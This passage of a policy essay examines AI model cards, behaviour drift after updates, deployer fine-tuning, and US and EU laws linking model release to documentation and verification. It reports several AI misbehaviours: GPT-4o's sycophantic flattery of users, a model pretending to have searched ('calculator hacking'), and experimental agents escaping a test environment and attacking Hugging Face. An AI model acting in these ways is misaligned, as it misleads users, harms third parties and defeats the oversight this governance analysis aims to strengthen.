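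Deployers could reasonably ask a host for an identifier that covers the weights, their precision and the default settings, and then audit the service occasionally. The auditor needs the identifier to know what to compare the service with, and the audits give the host a reason to keep the identifier accurate.

### Updates after the card

Outsiders can compare a closed model's answers with its earlier ones, even though they can't check it against published weights. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) did this for the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*. Both models got worse at some tasks and better at others, and the June version of GPT-4 followed fewer user instructions.

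The usual criticism is that the study confused behaviour with capability. If a model starts putting its code inside formatting marks, a program that tries to run the whole answer will record a failure even though the code is just as good. A lower score therefore doesn't prove that a model has lost any ability. The change in behaviour is still a problem for a deployer whose software can no longer read the answers.

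Some apparent drift is also chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Chen et al., 2026) found that, in two cases, the same version of a model contradicted its own earlier answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. A deployer who repeats 1,000 questions should therefore expect perhaps 28 to 70 answers to contradict the earlier ones, even if nobody has changed the model.

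In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and it became sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one likely contributor was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI completed the update on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

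This was at least partly a failure of testing. OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. A new model card would probably have reported the same good results. Monitoring revealed the problem within two days, but the update had already reached ChatGPT's users.

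Documentation could still have helped users connect the change in answers with the change in the model. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024 without changing its name. It expected this update to be subtle, so it did not proactively announce it. OpenAI later admitted that its release notes had said too little and promised to explain the known limitations of future updates, including small ones.

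*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reviews a similar problem from 2026. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A provider can attach such a name to a new version without telling anyone, so a deployer who changed nothing might have ended up with a noticeably different product. Two tests can't show when the change happened or whether it lasted.

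Behaviour can vary considerably even without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more within a single release than between consecutive releases, although system prompt changes may explain part of this. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions over four weeks of conversations, and that changes in the users' state did not explain the decline. A mental health service that noticed such a decline would need dated version identifiers to find out whether an update caused it.

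Developers can offer fixed versions and publish a dated card and change log for each update, whether or not the law requires it. A fixed version gives the deployer time to test each update before switching, but a deployer that stays on an old version may miss a safety fix.

A model card sometimes needs correcting even though the model hasn't changed. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low" instead of "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Someone reading an older card would not know that the company had become less confident. A card written before release can't describe later updates or discoveries, so deployers need to check for a newer version.

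### Changes by the deployer

Deployers often alter models, and most of the engineers Jiang and colleagues interviewed did so by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on tasks unrelated to the one it is meant to improve. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of computer code, with settings that changed the weights only slightly. They had the original and fine-tuned models continue Wikipedia passages in five languages. After just one pass through the examples, their test distinguished the two models more than half the time. This shows that the text changed, but not that it got worse.

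Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can weaken those refusals even if the deployer only wanted the model to write better code. This is a good reason to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning. The bank from the earlier examples could fine-tune a model on harmless customer questions and get a better loan assistant with weaker safeguards, and the original developer's model card would not show the change.

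A system prompt can change a model's behaviour without any training. OpenAI curbed much of GPT-4o's sycophancy by editing the system prompt before it restored the old weights. A deployer's instructions can also make a model worse, for example by telling a sales assistant never to disagree with a customer. Developers can test for some of these effects. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts than its predecessor.

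Some failures can occur only when a model has tools. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator and pretends to have searched, so a test without the browser would never have found it. Agents are harder to test because one task may involve hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files or websites that change. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a model acting as judge mistook the simulated record for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the team gave the simulating model a copy of the original files and examples of past responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

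That method requires detailed records of how people have used similar tools, which a developer won't have for a deployer's private systems. The developer can test common changes and state in the card which ones make the reported results unreliable, but a card written before release can't cover a fine-tune, prompt or tool that doesn't exist yet. Only the deployer's own tests and monitoring can show how those later changes affect the model's behaviour.

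Ordinary business statistics are not enough for such monitoring. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) notes that companies already track clicks, response times and how many users return. These figures show whether a product meets the company's goals, but not, for example, whether it helps people check its answers. A bank's customers may spend months using a loan assistant that confidently gives wrong advice, so the bank also needs someone to check a random sample of the advice against its lending rules.

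## Laws that tie release to documentation

A developer has a reason to leave a weakness out of its model card if describing it would lose customers. Laws can counter this incentive, but existing laws differ greatly in how much they require and in the consequences of ignoring them.

### Four strengths of condition

Suppose a developer reports in a system card that its model refused 99% of requests for help with making weapons. The weakest kind of law requires the developer to publish the card but doesn't require the figure to be correct. A stronger kind requires the developer to attest to the figure and penalizes a false one. A third kind requires an outsider to verify the figure by repeating the test or inspecting the records. Under the strongest kind, the developer may not release the model until a regulator approves it.

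Attestation deters lies but does little about honest mistakes, which an outsider with enough access might catch. Approval, unlike the other three, is a judgement about the model as well as the document. A regulator could accept that the 99% figure is accurate and still decide that it isn't good enough.

| Law or proposal | Strength | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish; attest to statements about catastrophic risk | 1 January 2026 |
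| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | The same, plus yearly verification | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Attest for most; verify for some | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Attest to a regulator that can verify later | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
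| EU training-content template and California's AB 2013 | Publish | Already in force |
| US federal purchasing rules | Give documents to the buyer | 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act and SAFE AI Act | Verify, with a government power to block | Not law |
| MONITOR Act | Approval | Not law |

Several laws in this table set a documentation deadline at or before release, but a developer that misses it pays a fine while the model stays available. A law's place in the table therefore doesn't show whether breaking it stops a release.

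### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or have started to. By a common rule of thumb,

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

so a model trained on 10 trillion tokens crosses the line at about 1.7 trillion parameters. Most of the models on Hugging Face are far below it. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) explains that the heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

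The law's central section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report has seven basic fields: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold could comply in seven short lines, with no test results or information about training data.

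Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took under their own safety framework. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the kinds of conduct that count: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and escape from human control. The law therefore doesn't require a developer to tell a hospital how often its model gets drug doses wrong.

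Developers may put the required information in a longer document, and the law names system cards and model cards as examples. The leading laboratories already published most of this information voluntarily, so the main change for them is the deadline. Publishing a card late, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, would now break the law if the model is above the computing threshold. But a system card published at release still gives deployers no time to read it before the model is available.

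A developer also has some influence over when it owes a new report, because its framework must describe how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require one. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle. A company that expected the same of a similar update today might conclude that it owed no report.

Besides requiring publication, the law bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, so a company whose careful tests missed a danger has not broken it. The ban does not cover claims about ordinary performance, so Meta's use of a leaderboard score from a customised version of Llama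 4 would have to be judged under other laws.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they can without undermining that reason, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers can then at least see that something is missing, and investigators can ask for the original.

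The California attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that just meets the revenue threshold for a large developer takes in that much in about 17 hours. Section 22757.12 does not halt a release if the report is late, incomplete or false.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. So far, the rules for companies are much more developed than public verification. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, but section 22757.12 does not require anyone outside the company to check a transparency report before the model is released.

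### The complaint about Astra

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. In September 2026, OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra became a test of that requirement. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, had made a complaint about the release.

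In May, OpenAI published the framework that the law requires, called the Frontier Governance Framework. It commits the company to assess each new model in four categories: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. The model gets a tier from one to three in each category, and each tier requires particular safeguards. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and Astra in September, but published no tier for any of them. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations.

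OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complies with SB 53. It cited its system cards, in which it assesses models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework. The company called the framework the foundation of its approach to serious risks and said a newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements.

The text of the law partly supports the complaint. Developers must summarise the assessments required by their framework, including the results. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it did not do what its framework promised, and if it assigned them privately, it left the results out of its reports. OpenAI could answer that its existing tests are the assessment and that a tier is only a label, which a summary doesn't need. This answer is fairly convincing for cyber offence, where the Astra card shows the company's highest risk rating, but less so for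 loss of control, which according to the Midas Project has no category in the Preparedness Framework. The card reports tests of whether Astra exceeds its permissions, but a reader can't tell from them which tier the model belongs in, or which safeguards OpenAI has therefore promised.

The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Fortune (2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk and released it without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required for such models. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had clarified the meaning in the model's own safety report, which suggests that a company that writes its own rules can also decide what they mean when it releases a model.

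Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". The wording on amendments may give developers even more freedom. A large developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could perhaps loosen a rule, release a model the next day and announce the change four weeks later.

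Still, an outside group with no special access found the missing tiers by comparing two public documents, the second of which OpenAI might not have published without the law. The attorney general decides whether to act on the discovery, and any penalty would be small. The maximum would be $3 million if a court counted each release as one violation, or $12 million if it counted every missing category separately.

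As of early December, California does not appear to have taken any public action over the tiers, but it has acted against OpenAI over a separate incident. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena in the investigation of the attack at the end of September, and the state sued OpenAI on 16 November.

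The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous without proper oversight and misled the public about its safeguards. The suit rests on California's older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, and its caption does not cite SB 53. Lansing (2026), in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*, quotes a later passage with the same legal basis, consumer protection and nuisance. One advantage of these older laws is that they let the state ask the court, as it does here, to order OpenAI to change its conduct as well as to pay.

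The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If this is true, even a state attorney general had trouble seeing what happened inside the company. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in Barmann (2026), *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, said that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

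### Harm before release

The attack on Hugging Face showed a limit of any law that ties documentation to release. The models involved were still experimental, so no transparency report was due. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident fell entirely outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, and that the public learned of OpenAI's role because the company disclosed it. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days.

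According to Fortune (2026), SB 53 generally requires a company to tell the state within 15 days when unauthorised access to a model, or loss of control of one, causes injury or damage, and within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An intrusion into another company's computers that hurts nobody may not have to be reported.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This narrow definition might not cover an agent that damaged a system without reading anything confidential. But it would move part of the duty to the stage at which the July attack began, which better system cards could not do.

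### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than California's law. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing, the governor negotiated changes that, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), were designed to bring the act into line with many of California's provisions. The final act drops the ban and requires large developers to publish a framework and a transparency report for each new model. Its thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million are the same as California's.

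Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) describes as modelled substantially on the other two laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes all three states' oversight as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All three states also forbid materially false statements about risk or compliance.

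| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
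| Main agency | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

Illinois differs in requiring an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with laws that rely on developers' own documents and self-reported compliance. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it complies with the framework requirements. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed and for five years after that.

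An audit of this kind could settle the dispute over Astra's tiers. The Midas Project can see only what OpenAI published, so it can't tell whether the company assigned tiers and kept them private. An auditor with access to internal records could find out quickly, and the answer would show which duty, if either, OpenAI had broken.

The audit comes too late to inform a release. If a company launches a model in February and its auditor reports in December, deployers will have used the model for ten months before anyone outside the company confirms that it followed its own framework. By then the company may have replaced the model, as Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 after about two months. The auditor checks compliance with a framework that the company wrote, so a company that promises little can pass easily. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement that has caused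 problems in financial accounting.

One Illinois rule is a condition in the strict sense. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency. The agency publishes a list of the developers that have filed, which suggests that the filings are more a register of companies than a report on each model. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid charges. A year of fines comes to $365,000, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers, so a developer could treat even this condition as a modest fee.

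This filing rule takes effect in January 2027, a year before the framework and audit duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the act, also put the start of transparency reports in 2028. Only public authorities can enforce the act, so a deployer that relied on a misleading report can't sue under it.

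Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because the large laboratories operate in all three states. This seems right as long as the laws survive. A presidential order of December 2025 is meant to limit state regulation of AI, and in August KPMG could not tell whether the government would use it against these laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further signs of agreement on publishing safety frameworks.

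### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has two sets of documentation duties. The older duties treat AI as a product, like a lift or a toy, and apply to systems for particular high-risk uses. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* notes that general-purpose models don't fit this approach, and the Act deals with them separately.

Under Article 11 of the EU AI Act, a bank that builds a program to score loan applicants, which is a high-risk use, must compile a technical file before putting the program into service. Annex IV lists what the file must contain, including the system's purpose and design, its risk management, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed. Where relevant, the file must also include "datasheets" that describe the training data, its provenance, and how the developer selected, labelled and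 cleaned it. The bank must give the file to regulators on request but does not have to publish it.

If the bank sells the program to other lenders, Article 13 also requires it to give them instructions for use. These cover the system's accuracy, the circumstances in which it may create risks and, where appropriate, its performance for the specific groups it is meant to assess. Reporting performance by group is close to the disaggregated evaluation that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018, but it would be compulsory, unlike their model card. A lender that learned from the instructions that the program makes more errors on younger applicants could send those cases to a person.

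The last step is a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. For most high-risk uses, including credit scoring, the provider (here, the bank) does this itself, then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. For now, this attestation has the same weakness as IBM's FactSheets, the lack of a complete standard to check against, because the European technical standards are unfinished.

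An outside body must carry out the assessment in some cases, including remote biometric identification when the developer has not fully applied recognised standards, and many products that already need outside certification, such as AI in medical devices. The developer can't lawfully sell such a system until the body has certified it, so this verification works much like approval for the developer.

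Europe also penalizes missing paperwork more heavily than California does. Under Article 83, an authority that finds no technical file or declaration can order the company to fix this, and if the company doesn't, the authority must restrict the system or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines for breaching a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, 3% is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

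The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. A July 2026 article in the National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists itself, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

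### General-purpose models in the European Union

If the bank's program runs on another company's language model, the bank needs help to complete its file. Article 53 therefore requires developers of general-purpose models to give businesses that build on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limits, and to keep technical documentation for the AI Office. Developers of open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens reaches the Act's threshold at roughly 170 billion parameters.

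The Commission's code of practice of July 2025 includes a template, the Model Documentation Form. It covers the model's architecture, size, distribution, licensing and intended uses, as well as the training process, data, computing power and energy. It also has a field for evidence that a model is authentic, such as a hash of its files. The form lists who should receive each item: the AI Office, national authorities or the businesses that build on the model.

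The European form is far more detailed than California's seven fields, but developers don't have to publish it, so most people, including journalists, novelists and rival companies, can't see it. Regulators can get the full form, though they have to ask for some of the most useful items, such as the exact amount of computing power. California's report is available to deployers and the public but may contain little. Under the European rules, only the summary of training content is public, and OpenAI's summary for Astra showed how vague that can be.

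The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. In 2025, Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still comply with Article 53 of the AI Act, but they must show this another way. Signatories whose models pose a systemic risk agree to send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards around the time of release. The office doesn't have to approve the report before the company releases the model.

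These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. The AI Office could not issue fines until 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after that date. A request is an early step, but a developer that answers it with false or misleading information can face a fine of up to 3% of its turnover or €15 million. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A documentation failure could therefore take a general-purpose model off the European market, but only after the model's release.

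### Federal purchasing rules

The US government has no general law of this kind, but it does require documentation for the language models it buys. In December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04, which directs federal agencies to obtain at least four things from companies that sell them language models: an acceptable-use policy; model, system or data cards; guidance for users; and a way for users to report bad answers. The memorandum carries out a presidential order against what the order calls "woke AI", so its purpose is to help agencies judge whether a model is truthful and politically neutral, not to address catastrophic risk.

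This is a condition of selling to an agency, so a company that ignores it can still release its model to everyone else. But the agency gets the documents before it chooses a supplier, when they are most useful to a deployer. If the model card has too little detail, the agency can pick another supplier, which is simpler than suing. The presidential order also requires contracts to make the supplier pay for removing a model if the agency ends the contract because the supplier broke its terms.

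The rules let each supplier choose its own tests, so an agency may still be unable to compare two model cards. A buyer this large could require every bidder to run the same tests, as it might for body armour or tyres.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, although Barmann noted in November that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic supported a comprehensive bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main proposals as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

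Only the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. These evaluators could see test logs and training records that never reach a system card, so their checks would be the most thorough in any of these laws or proposals. The checks could also begin before release, early enough to catch an incident like the one in July.

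A power to block is weaker than a requirement for approval because a model can be released if the regulator does nothing. Suppose companies submit 40 models a year and the agency has the staff to review 25. Under the MONITOR Act, which requires approval, the remaining 15 models would have to wait, even if they were safe. Under the other two, which only let the agency block a release, those 15 would go on sale without a review, even if some were dangerous.

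Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in the summer of 2028, about six months after the Illinois audits.

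## The arguments for making observability a condition of release

Most laws now in force let a developer release a model once it has published its own account of it. Supporters of a stricter rule want someone else to be able to check that account first. Their thesis, in its general form, is:

> A developer may release a model only if a named party can establish named properties of it.

A legislature that adopts the thesis has to specify who must be able to establish what about a model, and how precisely. It might say that a developer may release a model only if the EU's AI Office can establish, to within one percentage point, how often the model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent. The office would have to be able to check the developer's figure, so publishing it in a system card would not be enough. California's SB 53 falls short of the thesis because it does not require that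 a regulator be able to check such figures.

The rule in this example sets no limit on the measured result. If the AI Office finds that the model gives usable instructions 30% of the time, the developer has met the condition, and only a separate safety standard could stop the release. A model that nobody can measure stays off the market even if it is safe. A legislature that chose a property such as "never deceives anyone" would in effect ban every model, because no number of tests can establish that a model has that property.

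### Irreversibility

1. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall them.
2. Some models have dangerous properties that a competent outsider could find before release.
3. Before an irreversible step, a check is worthwhile if it prevents more harm, on average, than it costs.
4. For the most capable models, such a check would prevent more harm than it costs.
5. So developers should not publish the weights of these models until a named outsider can establish whether they have the dangerous properties.

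The comparison of harm and cost can be written as

q × d × H > c

where q is the chance that a model has a serious flaw, d is the chance that the check finds it, H is the harm if the developer releases the flawed model, and c is the cost of the check, including the delay. Suppose 2% of models have a flaw that would do $5 billion of damage, and a check costing $20 million finds 60% of these flaws. The check then prevents an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × $5 billion = $60 million of damage per model, three times its cost.

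The argument is much weaker for hosted models, because a company can switch them off. OpenAI began restoring the earlier GPT-4o within days of its sycophantic update. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* describes a more drastic case, in which US export controls led Anthropic to pull both the widely available Fable and the version of Mythos offered to selected organisations. If a quick withdrawal limits the damage in the example to 5% of the total, the check prevents only $3 million of damage and is not worth $20 million.

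But withdrawing a model doesn't undo the harm it has already done. Someone who has obtained instructions for a weapon still has them, and someone who has stolen a database still has the data. The company also has to notice the harm before it can act, which may take years if the model is giving bad advice about loans. For hosted models, the argument therefore applies to the few kinds of harm that are severe and hard to reverse, and gives little reason to delay a release over ordinary mistakes.

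Even for open weights, a check prevents harm only if the model adds to the danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) urged policymakers to focus on this marginal risk, the risk beyond what earlier technologies pose. If people can already download an equally capable model, blocking another achieves little. The outsider also has to test the model with its safeguards removed, since people who want to misuse it will remove them. The argument is therefore strongest for an open-weight model that is more capable than any model people can already download.

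### Hidden quality

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explained how bad used cars can drive good ones off the market when buyers can't tell them apart. The same can happen with AI models. Suppose a safe model is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 70 to make, while an unsafe one is worth 20 and costs 10. Half of the models on sale are unsafe. A buyer who can't tell which is which will offer at most

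0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60

This doesn't cover the 70 it costs to develop a safe model, so safe developers leave the market or stop spending money on safety. Buyers then realise that only unsafe models are left and offer 20. Each sale of a safe model would have made the buyer and developer 30 better off between them, but none takes place.

1. Buyers can't tell safe models from unsafe ones.
2. They therefore offer a price based on the average model.
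3. That price is too low to cover the cost of making a safe one.
4. If an outsider had to be able to establish each model's safety before release, buyers could tell the models apart and pay more for the safe ones.
5. So the law should require this.

Whether the price is too low depends on the share of models that are safe, s. Buyers offer 100s + 20(1 − s), which reaches 70 when s is 62.5%. Above that share, safe developers stay in business even though buyers can't identify them.

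Buyers can also learn more about a model's quality than the example suggests. A deployer that pays by the request can try a model for a week and stop using it if it performs badly. A week of ordinary use reveals common mistakes, but it is unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations or only when an attacker hides instructions in an email. The hidden-quality problem is most serious for such rare failures.

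Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom raised a deeper objection in separate papers in 1981. They showed that, under certain conditions, sellers of good products will disclose their quality without any law, and everyone else will then have to follow. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of model, worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 to buyers, and developers can prove their model's value at no cost.

| Models whose developers are still silent | What buyers offer for one of them | Whose developers now gain by disclosing |
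|---|---|---|
| 100, 80, 60, 40, 20 | 60 | 100 and 80 |
| 60, 40, 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 40, 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | None |

Economists call this process unravelling. By the end, buyers know that any developer who discloses nothing is selling a model worth 20, so they would learn nothing new if a law forced that developer to disclose.

AI developers have not behaved this way. xAI discloses far less than IBM but remains in the market, and Chae and colleagues found little sign that demand drives documentation. Several of the conditions for unravelling don't hold.

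Most importantly, buyers must be able to trust what developers disclose. If the developer of an unsafe model can also write "our model is safe" and nobody can check, the statement is worthless and the price stays at 60. The developer must also know how good its model is, but evaluations can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Buyers must treat missing information as bad news, but a buyer who never opens the model card won't notice a missing section.

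Disclosure also has to be cheap. If proving a model's value costs 25 in the five-model example, the developers of the two best models still disclose, but the developer of the third would keep only 60 − 25 = 35, less than the 40 it gets by staying silent. Unravelling stops there, and the three worst kinds of model remain indistinguishable. For some developers, the risk of a copyright suit over their training data is one such cost.

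These failures support trustworthy checks more clearly than compulsory ones. In the original example, a safe developer could pay up to 30 for a certificate that buyers believe and still break even, so it might buy one voluntarily. California is trying this approach. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that a law known as SB 813 creates a tier of government-credentialed auditors that no company has to hire.

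The hidden-quality argument also does not cover catastrophic risk, because most of the victims would not be customers. A law firm that wants a model to summarise contracts loses nothing if the same model could help a stranger make a virus, so it won't pay extra for one that can't. Better information would not correct the price, and the argument for a compulsory check has to rest on the harm to outsiders.

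### Accountability

1. To hold a developer responsible for harm, a court or regulator has to find out what the developer knew and did.
2. Some of that evidence exists only if someone recorded it at the time.
3. A developer that fears blame has a reason not to record it.
4. So the law should require the records before release, while it is still possible to make them.

Nobody can now determine how many authors BookCorpus had, because its collectors didn't save the names. Similarly, if a developer runs a safety test, dislikes the result and keeps no record, an investigator may never learn about the test.

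The argument justifies a duty to keep records, but not a duty to disclose them as a condition of release. Businesses have to keep receipts for the tax office, but they don't have to submit them before opening a shop. A developer could similarly keep its test records private and hand them over when a court asks.

Supporters reply that an investigator who asks for the records two years later may not be able to tell whether they are original. A condition of release could require the developer to give the regulator a hash of its test logs, training records and approvals. If harm followed, the investigator could demand the files and use the hash to check whether they had changed since release. The deposit would cost almost nothing and keep the contents secret, but it would not prove that the records were complete or true.

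Records also achieve little unless somebody can act on them. Bommasani and colleagues describe transparency as a means, not an end, and warn that it often can't secure accountability without a way to verify what companies disclose. They also suggest protecting employees who report risks that breach their company's safety policy but not the law. An employee may be the only person who can tell an investigator about an unrecorded test.

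### Evidence for policy

1. Lawmakers need evidence about AI risks to write good rules.
2. Developers hold most of that evidence.
3. If developers can choose what to publish, they will publish too little, and the choice will favour them.
4. A duty to disclose at every release, with outside checks, would produce evidence that is more complete and more reliable.
5. So the law should attach this duty to release.

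The Carnegie Endowment study that Ziosi co-wrote in November 2026 describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policy, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The study defends SB 53 partly as a way to obtain that evidence. SB 53's "trust but verify" approach comes from the California expert report, which the governor requested after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047.

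Bommasani and colleagues support this approach with examples from other industries. Tobacco companies drowned out independent research linking smoking to lung cancer, which delayed regulation and left smokers less able to make an informed choice. Energy companies' internal documents contained simulations that predicted damage from climate change, and outside assessment could have helped policymakers act sooner. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives. Their comparison relies only on the weaker claim that a company with money at stake should not be the sole source of evidence about its product.

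However, the expert report takes no position on any particular bill, and its argument doesn't require a government to stop a release. Lawmakers could get much of the same evidence by requiring companies to file quarterly reports and report accidents. The quarterly reports would also cover models that a company uses internally and never releases.

If companies must report at every release, they can't wait for a flattering moment. A company that reports only when it wants to will show lawmakers its best models and its best tests. Reports on every release also let lawmakers look for trends, such as whether models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. This is a good argument for publishing and verifying reports at release, but a much weaker one for blocking a release when the evidence is incomplete, since a fine might be enough to make companies report.

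### What outside verification needs

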